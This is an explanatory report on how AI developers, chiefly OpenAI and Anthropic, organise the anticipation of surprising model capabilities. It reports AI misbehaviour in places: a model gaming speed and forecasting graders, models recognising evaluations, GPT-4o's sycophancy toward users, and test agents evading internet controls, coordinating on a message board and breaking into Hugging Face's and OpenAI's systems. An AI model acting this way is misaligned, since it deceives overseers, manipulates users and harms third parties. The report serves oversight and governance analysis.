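# Who in an AI developer is responsible for anticipating surprising capabilities

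## What a capability surprise is and what anticipating one involves

A capability surprise occurs when an AI model turns out to be able to do something that its developer did not expect, or did not expect so soon. Such surprises can happen because the developer of a large model chooses its data, size and training method but not each of its abilities, which staff discover by testing and using the model. Many surprises are harmless, but some matter a great deal because the ability would help a user break into computer networks or make a weapon, or would help the model itself get around its developer's checks.

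OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other large developers employ people to anticipate these surprises. The teams have different names and often share the work, so we use the term "anticipation function" for everyone whose job is to spot, forecast, test for and report surprises. Their findings only help if they reach someone who can hold back a model, which depends on how the company is organised.

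The term "capability surprise" comes from defence planning. The Defense Science Board (2009), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed events that had caught the United States off guard, from Pearl Harbor to the improvised bombs of the Iraq war. It separated "known" surprises, for which the country had clear evidence but failed to prepare, from "surprising" ones, whose early signs were mixed in with those of hundreds of other possibilities. The Board found that someone had foreseen nearly every event, but that the country had usually chosen the wrong warnings to act on. One of its examples is Albert Einstein's 1939 letter about a German atomic bomb. President Roosevelt responded with a study at $6,000 a year, and started the programme that became the Manhattan Project two years later.

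Hindsight probably makes this finding look stronger than it is. People who search the files after a disaster know which warning to look for, and nobody goes looking for the warnings that came to nothing. When the National Academies later restated the Board's two categories, they also left room for true surprises. An AI developer also differs from a defence ministry because what surprises it is its own product, which its staff can run and measure before anyone outside has seen it. This makes anticipation easier in some respects.

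### Three kinds of surprise

Developers test for abilities that worry them, but such an ability can still be a surprise if it arrives early. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, its members typically test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or do AI research on its own. Some also test for deception. Britain's AI Security Institute had been tracking AI models' cyber skills since 2023, with increasingly difficult tests, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Two years before, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the testers directed it to. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put the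 model roughly seven months ahead of trend at exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. The researchers were less sure that it was much better at finding flaws. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic had not aimed specifically at cyber skills, which followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

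An ability can also fall in a category that nobody tracks, in which case no test for it exists. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described this problem early, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They pointed out that a language model accepts any input on any subject, so entire areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody happens to type an input that reveals them. They were surprised to find that language models increasingly worked as simple recommendation systems as they grew, with hardly any training data for the purpose. They also had models predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They chose this task because they think nobody should use a language model for it, and they wanted to show how an objectionable ability can develop without anyone looking for it.

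In the remaining kind of surprise, odd behaviour reveals the ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, gives two examples. In a test that rewarded fast code, the model noticed a function that ran outside the timer and moved all the computation there, so that the timed part only looked up the result. In a forecasting test, it found the data that the grader used for marking and trained on them. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. The tests were meant to measure engineering skill, but they revealed an ability to find flaws in the marking. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that some models can now recognise when they are being evaluated. This related ability undermines testing in general.

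These kinds of surprise call for different people. Better forecasting helps with abilities that arrive earlier than expected. Finding an untracked ability, which forecasting doesn't help with, takes someone with the time and permission to explore a model without a checklist. Odd behaviour goes unnoticed unless someone reads what the model did as well as its score.

### Why predictable training still produces surprises

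While a model trains, its developer tracks the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as the developer increases data, computing power and model size, and this curve holds over several orders of magnitude. Ganguli and colleagues argued that this regularity is why companies are willing to pay for ever larger models.

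Individual abilities do not follow the curve in the same way. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where single days vary far more than seasonal averages. Loss is an average over everything the model might write, and three-digit addition is such a small part of it that models can go from failing at addition to doing it reliably while the average hardly changes.

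Arithmetic accounts for another part of the effect. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Somebody who measures finished tasks therefore sees the model go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, although its accuracy on each step rose by only nine percentage points.

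*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a general formula for how long a task a model can complete. If p is the model's accuracy per step, the longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Each time a developer removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors, the model can complete tasks about ten times as long.

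The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through the task and that the model never corrects itself, but real models depart from both assumptions. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns, accuracy per turn fell as the models' own earlier mistakes accumulated in the conversation, and using larger models did not reduce this effect. Models that reason at length before answering did not show it. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning version, completed more than a hundred. A new training method can therefore greatly improve an ability, and a forecast based on model size alone would miss the improvement.

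Some of the abruptness comes from all-or-nothing scoring, and giving credit for partial success smooths many curves. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 review, concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but do not remove it. For dangerous abilities, the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one anyway, because an attack that breaks down at the ninth of ten steps has failed.

Developers can forecast performance on some tasks more reliably than on others. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance tracked loss predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, it jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small differences in set-up could make a predictable trend erratic. Some of the models were very small by current standards, so the 39% figure may not hold for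 frontier models.

Methods have improved since. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses the loss on individual pieces of text instead of the average, and it predicts accuracy 44% better than a standard scaling law across 66 tasks. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when in training an ability will appear. The paper tests a prediction rule, fixed in advance, on ten new training runs of an unfamiliar configuration, and each time the ability appeared within the predicted interval. It scores a forecast by how early it comes at a given rate of false alarms, which is the measure a manager would want too. But a developer does not train its largest model ten times, and these methods all work only if someone has already named the ability and written a test for it.

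A cruder approach is to extend a trend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every six months. But the most capable models are hard to measure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, follows METR's practice of leaving out models whose time horizon at a 50% success rate exceeds 16 hours, and calls its projection an extrapolation, not a forecast. Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos Preview because few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model's capabilities precisely.

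Human forecasters have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers. Their median forecast for the top score on a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, they predicted 62%, and the result was 82%. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did. This is only one survey, but two of its clearest underestimates concerned abilities that developers test for because they are dangerous.

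### Six tasks, and who holds them

The Defense Science Board divided the management of surprise into steps, from scanning many possibilities to preparing a package that senior leaders could act on. For an AI developer, the work divides into six tasks. These can be spread across many different people or groups, as they were at Anthropic in the spring of 2026.

| Task | What it involves | Who held it at Anthropic |
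|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Looking for abilities that nobody yet tracks | Frontier Red Team, which probes the outer limits of models |
| Forecasting | Putting dates and probabilities on abilities already on the list | A new effort inside the Anthropic Institute |
| Testing | Measuring what a particular model can do | Frontier Red Team, other specialists and outside testers |
| Monitoring | Watching what models do once people use them | Societal Impacts team, among others |
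| Escalating | Passing a finding to someone who can act on it | Specialists, who write up findings for the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Deciding | Starting, stopping, delaying or releasing a model | The Responsible Scaling Officer on the risk analysis; the company on release |

In March 2026, Anthropic combined the Frontier Red Team and the Societal Impacts team in the Anthropic Institute, under co-founder Jack Clark. The forecasting effort was still in preparation at the time. The last two rows of the table draw on the Anthropic system card. Specialists document their findings and ask colleagues for comments. The Responsible Scaling Officer then determines how the findings affect the company's published risk assessment.

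Yet Anthropic made its largest decision about Mythos Preview, to withhold it from general release, outside that procedure. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework, did not require the decision. So a developer can have all six tasks covered on paper and still make its most important decision outside the procedure. In this case the decision was cautious, but a non-binding procedure would also have allowed an incautious one.

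### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the point when the capability is present or in use. Suppose that safeguards against a dangerous ability take six months to build, and a test reveals the ability two weeks before release. Even an accurate test would come too late for the safeguards to be ready on time. The company would have to delay the release by about five and a half months to build them, when customers are waiting and it has already spent its money. A warning seven months ahead would have avoided the delay. However, some early warnings will be wrong, and engineers will then have spent months on safeguards against an ability that did not appear.

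When an ability arrives earlier than forecast, the time to prepare for it shrinks by the same amount. Suppose a team expects an ability in twelve months and the company plans to start work on safeguards in month six. If the ability arrives seven months early, as Epoch AI estimates Mythos Preview's exploitation skills did, it arrives in month five, before that work has begun.

Release may also be the wrong date to count back from, since a company's own staff use a model first. Signs during training led Anthropic to hold a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before it opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use on February 24, 2026. The public announcement followed six weeks later, on April 7. That was enough time for Anthropic to restrict who got the model while it worked on safeguards for later ones. The company also admitted that, late in its evaluations, it had discovered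 oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

### Questions to put to each case

The people responsible for anticipating surprising capabilities can work in a central unit that watches all of a company's models and risks, or be embedded in the teams that build the models. Embedded staff are likely to see a strange training result on the day it appears, but they may answer to a manager whose launch is at stake. A central unit is further removed from the launch but may not hear of the result until weeks later, so many companies could reasonably want both.

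A team responsible for anticipating surprising capabilities can report to a research director, a product head, the chief executive or the board, and each has different reasons to welcome or resent bad news. The Defense Science Board wanted its proposed warning office to be high enough in the Pentagon to influence senior decisions.

A developer has to decide what the unit must report and how often. A unit that must report on a schedule doesn't have to judge whether a concern is serious enough to raise. In April 2026, Anthropic added to its policy a requirement that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, receive regular briefings.

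Most anticipation work is advice, which a manager may overrule. A decision right is the authority to start, stop, delay or release a model. The two are easy to confuse because a single body can hold both. Anthropic's trust receives briefings and may request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but neither power lets it stop a model. However, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one situation in which the trust and the board of directors must both approve a risk report: when the company's case for going ahead rests partly on the argument that its model adds little to existing risks.

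Finding out what happened when the unit gave a warning requires dated accounts of particular episodes, including who knew, whom they told, and whether anyone changed the plan for the model. Policies and organisation charts are of little use here because they describe what ought to happen.

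## OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, OpenAI made one team responsible for anticipating dangerous capabilities in its models. By August 2026, several leaders shared that responsibility, each covering different subjects, and OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagreed about whether the team still existed. In less than three years, the company had rewritten the document that set out the team's duties, changed the team's head at least twice and put its safety staff under a research executive.

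The duties come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of the company's frontier safety framework, dated December 18, 2023. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI tracked four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided. In each area, the team rated models low, medium, high or critical on a scorecard, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

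### Five duties and a monthly report

The Preparedness team designed and ran the tests behind the scorecard, and it checked that the definitions of the risk levels still suited the latest models. It watched for "unknown unknowns", OpenAI's term for catastrophic risks outside the four areas, and argued for adding new areas when it found such risks. It also forecast changes in risk and gave early warnings. It reported all this monthly, along with any protective measures it recommended. The team held or shared all six tasks of anticipation except deciding.

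OpenAI intended the Preparedness team to test models nearly continuously, before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. The team also had to test versions that OpenAI had trained further for a particular misuse, since tests of an ordinary version might not reveal what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

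Forecasting was meant to give OpenAI lead time, so the company attached obligations to forecasts as well as to test results. If the team forecast that a model would reach high risk, the company had to tighten security by the time the model did.

The search for unknown unknowns is harder to turn into a routine. The sample scorecard had a row for them, with its own risk rating. Aleksander Mądry, the professor who set up the team, listed the search among the framework's elements in a statement to the US Senate. In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, he argued that people thinking in a room will never come up with some of these risks, and that OpenAI would learn of them only by releasing models carefully and watching what people did with them. He is probably right about some of them. But a risk that first appears after release leaves the company no time to prepare, so his argument supports small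 releases that the company can undo, and someone still has to look for unknown risks before each release.

The team's monthly report went to an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and the board of directors, so a chief executive could not keep a finding from the board just by not passing it on. The leadership could, however, change how often the report came. OpenAI kept the reports internal, so outsiders cannot check whether the team wrote one every month or what anyone did in response.

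### Who could decide

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group brought together staff from across the company to weigh the evidence and recommend what to do. The chief executive or a delegate appointed its members and chair in consultation with the board, and could reappoint members after their one-year terms. The chair made the final decision within the group. OpenAI told the group to make its recommendations no more disruptive than safety required and to treat a pause as a last resort.

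The Preparedness team made its case in its report, and the advisory group judged the evidence. The group's chair then sent the case to the leadership with a draft of possible next steps, and copied in the board and the Preparedness team. The leadership made the decision, which the board could review, reverse or replace with a different course. If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could request a fast track, in which the group would handle the report urgently and the chair would arrange an immediate response with the leadership.

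The advisory group could not block decisions. OpenAI wrote that the leadership could decide without the group, which had no ability to "filibuster". The chief executive therefore made the decisions, subject to the board, and everyone else gave advice. This makes it clear who is accountable, but the people who judged the evidence owed their seats to the person who would decide on it. The board was the main check on this, but it could only reverse a decision it knew about in time, so it mattered that the monthly report went straight to the directors.

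### A critical cyber risk, forecast six months ahead

OpenAI illustrated the procedure with a hypothetical case. In it, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective prompting technique. The team redoes its scaling estimates with the technique and projects that cybersecurity risk will reach the critical level within six months, once a new model finishes training. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in any software without human help, or could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

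The team puts the forecast in its report and requests a fast track. The advisory group accepts the evidence and the chief executive agrees. OpenAI must then stop training the model until it has safeguards that would bring the rating down to high, and it must strengthen its security against theft of the model. The advisory group consults other teams and draws up the measures, the chief executive approves them, and the board lets the decision stand. The Preparedness team keeps testing the model every month, with and without the safeguards. Before OpenAI resumes the training that would take the model to the critical level, an outside auditor checks that the safeguards work, if the company can find a qualified one. OpenAI could then continue developing the model, but it could not release it without bringing the rating down further, to medium.

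This design is sensible in several ways. The forecast is enough to stop training before any model has shown the ability. The warning comes from a better way of testing, which is realistic because a new technique can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. The fast track also helps, because without it, if the team finished its forecast the day after a monthly report, it would lose about a sixth of the six months waiting for the next one.

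The scenario is less helpful on what happens when people disagree, because it includes no disagreement. It does not include a chief executive who dismisses the forecast as speculative, although an executive with an expensive training run under way would have a strong incentive to do so. Capability forecasting has a mixed record, so the executive would sometimes be right. The scenario also assumes six months' notice. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company relied on tests from the previous few days when it concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in a real model, Astra.

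### What survived the 2025 rewrite

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on April 15, 2025. It does not name a Preparedness team or require a monthly report. Appendix B keeps the earlier decision process, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership decides and accepts any remaining risk, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may reverse the decision.

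| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Preparedness team | No named team; the advisory group recommends investments that forecasts show to be necessary |
| Unlisted risks | Preparedness team searches for them | A company-wide risk assessment, with no named owner |
| Reports | Monthly, to the advisory group, leadership and board | One for each covered release, to the advisory group |
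| Tests during training | At least at every doubling of effective compute | At a chosen point, if forecasts justify it |
| Fast track | Preparedness team may request it | "We" may request it |
| Final decision | Leadership | Leadership |
| Board | May reverse decisions; receives documents without asking | Committee may reverse decisions and require reports |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the scorecard tests | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
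| Safety drills | At least once a year | Deprioritised |

The change to the reports probably matters most for anticipation. OpenAI had begun to release models more often, because new reasoning methods could improve a model with less training than before, and it wanted automated tests that could keep up. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the Capabilities Report, which OpenAI writes for each covered release, as the scorecard's successor. The report helps leadership decide whether a particular model is ready. It is less useful for predicting what models will be able to do in six months, and OpenAI doesn't have to write one during periods without releases.

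The new rules also cover important agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and minor updates that turn out to have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The rule on minor updates applies only after somebody notices the increase, and the framework makes nobody in particular responsible for looking.

OpenAI set five conditions for tracking an ability. The harm it could lead to must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion did not, and OpenAI said it would address it through its other policies.

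OpenAI put abilities that might matter but did not meet the conditions into a new list of five "Research Categories": acting alone over long periods, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), surviving and replicating without help, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Some came from the old model autonomy area, and the last came from the old weapons area. OpenAI promised to study how each could lead to harm, develop tests for it and report periodically to the advisory group.

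This list is also the closest thing in the 2025 version to the search for unknown unknowns, but all five entries are abilities that someone at OpenAI had already thought of. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that the point of the earlier category was to treat unknown risks as a threat without having to identify them first. The objection seems right, although a row on a scorecard would not have found any of those risks by itself. The more serious loss is that a named team no longer has to fill in that row every month.

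The same critique describes the removal of the low and medium levels as a loss. OpenAI dropped them because they had played no part in how it carried out the work. A move from low to medium did not restrict a release, but it could give forecasters a needed early sign that the model might reach high next.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to critical abilities, the highest level on its scale. The 2025 framework requires the company to stop developing a model with such abilities until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

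### Leaders and reporting lines

OpenAI moved Mądry from running the team to another role in its research organisation in July 2024, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him as head of preparedness and left the role in 2025, while the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal, oversaw the work.

In December 2025, eight months after the Preparedness team had disappeared from the framework, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), this person would lead the technical strategy behind the framework and put it into practice. The post was in Safety Systems, the department that ran OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to take the job in February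 2026.

The reporting line above him changed in July. In a memo obtained by WIRED, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in under two years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Agarwal also left in July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

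OpenAI had also created posts for thinking further ahead, and they did not last either. Miles Brundage, senior adviser for "AGI readiness", worked on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). He resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI absorbed his team into others. When he left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

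In February 2026, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist" (Ropek, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026). Achiam had left by mid-August. Appendix B gives no role to a chief futurist or a readiness adviser. Under the 2023 framework, any team could propose changes through the monthly report. After April 2025, people in such posts had to rely on their standing with the leadership or on the channel any employee can use to raise concerns about how OpenAI follows the framework.

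### Whether the team still exists

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. After about five months as head of preparedness, Scandinaro had moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI. OpenAI described the reorganization as streamlining.

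On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had not disbanded the team. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain as head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, specialists divide the work by subject, and OpenAI mentions no successor to Scandinaro in its statement. The remaining dispute is whether people who share a manager but have no leader of their own count as a team. For anticipating surprising capabilities, it matters more which duties are still assigned to someone. OpenAI's three subjects are the three that the 2025 framework tracks, so each tracked area has a leader. OpenAI names nobody for the Research Categories or for risks outside both sets of categories.

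Dividing the work by subject also makes it easier to miss dangers that combine several abilities. OpenAI's own 2025 framework gives an example, warning that a model with strong cyber skills that could also act alone for long periods might get around OpenAI's monitoring, and that the company could then lose track of every other risk. A cyber specialist would see only part of this problem, because the ability to act alone for long periods falls under a Research Category. Jain could consider both abilities together, but also has to run the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

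### The framework and the board since August 2026

On the day of the denial, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had called it the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks as recently as May, when it published a separate framework for legal compliance (OpenAI, 2026). After that came the Astra finding and a break-in by another unreleased model at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that OpenAI had underestimated what the model behind the break-in could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

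OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the revision would bring together the company's safeguards across training and release and better reflect what future models can do. It announced no new forecasting duty and no return to regular reports. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, but it announced this revision eleven days after saying that Astra might already have reached it. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating, still under the existing framework. The company therefore had to work out safeguards for critical abilities when it already had a model that needed them.

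The board's role is less clear than Appendix B suggests. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch story, reports that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the Safety and Security Committee. Syzov's Ukrainian version of the story (2026) adds that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. Under Appendix B, the leadership makes that decision and the committee may reverse it. Both descriptions could be accurate if the committee reviews every major release. If it reviews only some, the leadership has the final say on the others. A committee that steps in only when it objects can miss a warning more easily than one whose approval is required, because it has to hear of the problem first. The 2025 framework dropped the promise to send the board documents without its asking.

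Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee in September 2026 and probably takes warnings seriously. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

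In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, wrote to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They believed they had followed the company's norms at the time, and said that OpenAI had still been developing its policies on working with outsiders during the Hugging Face investigation. They asked for clear rules on how staff may work with independent safety organisations. The letter is relevant to escalation because OpenAI's channel for raising concerns is only useful if employees think they can safely use it. However, it is one side's account of the dispute, and it does not describe a warning that failed to reach the right people.

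### Embedded or separate

Chen's case for the merger rests mostly on timing. According to WIRED, he wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter. He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. If a company releases a model every six weeks, and a separate team needs two weeks to get access to it, two to test it and two to write up the results, the findings arrive on release day. Staff who work beside the people training the model can test unfinished versions and point out problems while it is still easy to change course. The Next Web adds that a central unit can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them.

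Critics answer that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product, The Next Web reports. A serious disagreement between separate safety and research departments is likely to reach the chief executive, but a vice-president who runs both can settle it without anyone more senior hearing about it.

The critics can fairly be told that separate teams at OpenAI did not have much leverage either, because they still depended on the leadership for what they needed. The Preparedness team never had even the formal power to block a release. The Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, had its own leaders and a promise of 20% of the company's computing power. *Fortune* reported that it never received what OpenAI had promised. The company dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left,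 and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, only weeks after the merger. Defenders of the merger can also cite this, but it is weak evidence, because OpenAI had not said who made the decision and might have made the same one under the old structure.

Separating where staff work from who receives their findings resolves most of the disagreement. Chen gives good reasons for putting testers next to the people who train models, but those reasons don't justify sending the testers' findings up through research alone. OpenAI could leave its specialists where they are and have them send a monthly report directly to the Safety and Security Committee, much as the Preparedness team was supposed to do for the whole board in 2023. This would take few resources and would not slow a release unless the committee chose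 to act.

OpenAI has since tried something similar with outsiders. On November 16, 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would begin assessing OpenAI's work from inside the company. The protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors get some of the closeness that Chen wanted for safety staff, but OpenAI does not employ them. Their task is to evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, so OpenAI's own staff remain responsible for forecasting new capabilities and searching for unlisted ones.

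## Three warnings inside OpenAI and what became of each

A warning inside a company can fail at three points. Staff may not notice the problem, they may notice it but not tell anyone who could act, or the person they tell may decide to carry on. The first failure calls for better tests and more attentive testers, the second for a clearer way to report problems to people who can act, and the third for a different person making the decision. The record of three episodes at OpenAI between April 2025 and September 2026 is detailed enough to distinguish these failures, although OpenAI wrote most of it.

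### Testers' misgivings about GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company expected users to find the change subtle and did not actively announce it. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was a change in behaviour rather than a new skill, but it surprised OpenAI as an untracked ability would, because nobody had a test for it.

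OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. Staff ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced model designers spent time talking to the new version in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

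Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Others at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. No step in the launch process connected the people who understood the risk with the testers who sensed a problem with this update.

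The testers' misgivings reached whoever approved the launch. OpenAI writes that it had to decide whether to hold the update back on subjective impressions alone, when the automated tests and A/B results looked good. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. Testers probably find something slightly off in many versions that turn out to be fine, and a manager who held back every such version would release very little. OpenAI's account has no figures on how often testers' impressions had been right before, so it is hard to know how much weight they deserved.

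The A/B results, however, deserved less weight than they got. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early assessment was that the update's combined changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Most users will rate a model trained to please them favourably, whether or not it has improved. The testers were judging the model against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Their impressions were vague but more independent than another favourable user metric would have been.

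OpenAI completed the two-day rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message). On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Mądry had expected some risks to be discovered by watching released models, and OpenAI discovered this one that way, but only after the rollout was complete.

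Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. These changes address both failures, since the tests make the problem easier to notice and the rule makes it easier to act on a tester's doubts. But OpenAI did not say who may invoke the rule or who had weighed the testers' doubts against the user metrics, and nothing in its account gives testers the right to stop a launch.

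### What staff knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking skill, OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give dates for what people inside the company saw and did. Both use "agents" to mean copies of a model that work through a task on their own using software tools.

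| Date in 2026 | Who | What they saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Traced a security alert to a hacking test and the message board; advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5–6 | Incident responders and their leaders | Found that agents had compromised an internal service; rebuilt it and removed known weaknesses |
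| July 7 | OpenAI, with no person or team named | Resumed the hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI | The models broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge |
| July 17 | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether a break-in it had just disclosed affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | Incident responders | Investigated a new alert, began stopping the tests and linked their own models to the break-in |

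Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. At least one team noticed agents communicating and getting online about six weeks before the break-in, but neither of OpenAI's accounts explains what the team did with this information. They do say that the leaders in charge of detection and response on July 5 did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

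By July 5, the on-call responders had known about the message board for eight days. Two groups at OpenAI had the information, but it had not reached the people running the response. This was mainly a failure to pass on a warning, though the public record doesn't show where the warning stopped. The team that saw the signs in May may have told nobody, or it may have told a manager who let the matter drop. A company would fix the first problem by telling staff what to report, and the second by giving them another way to report it.

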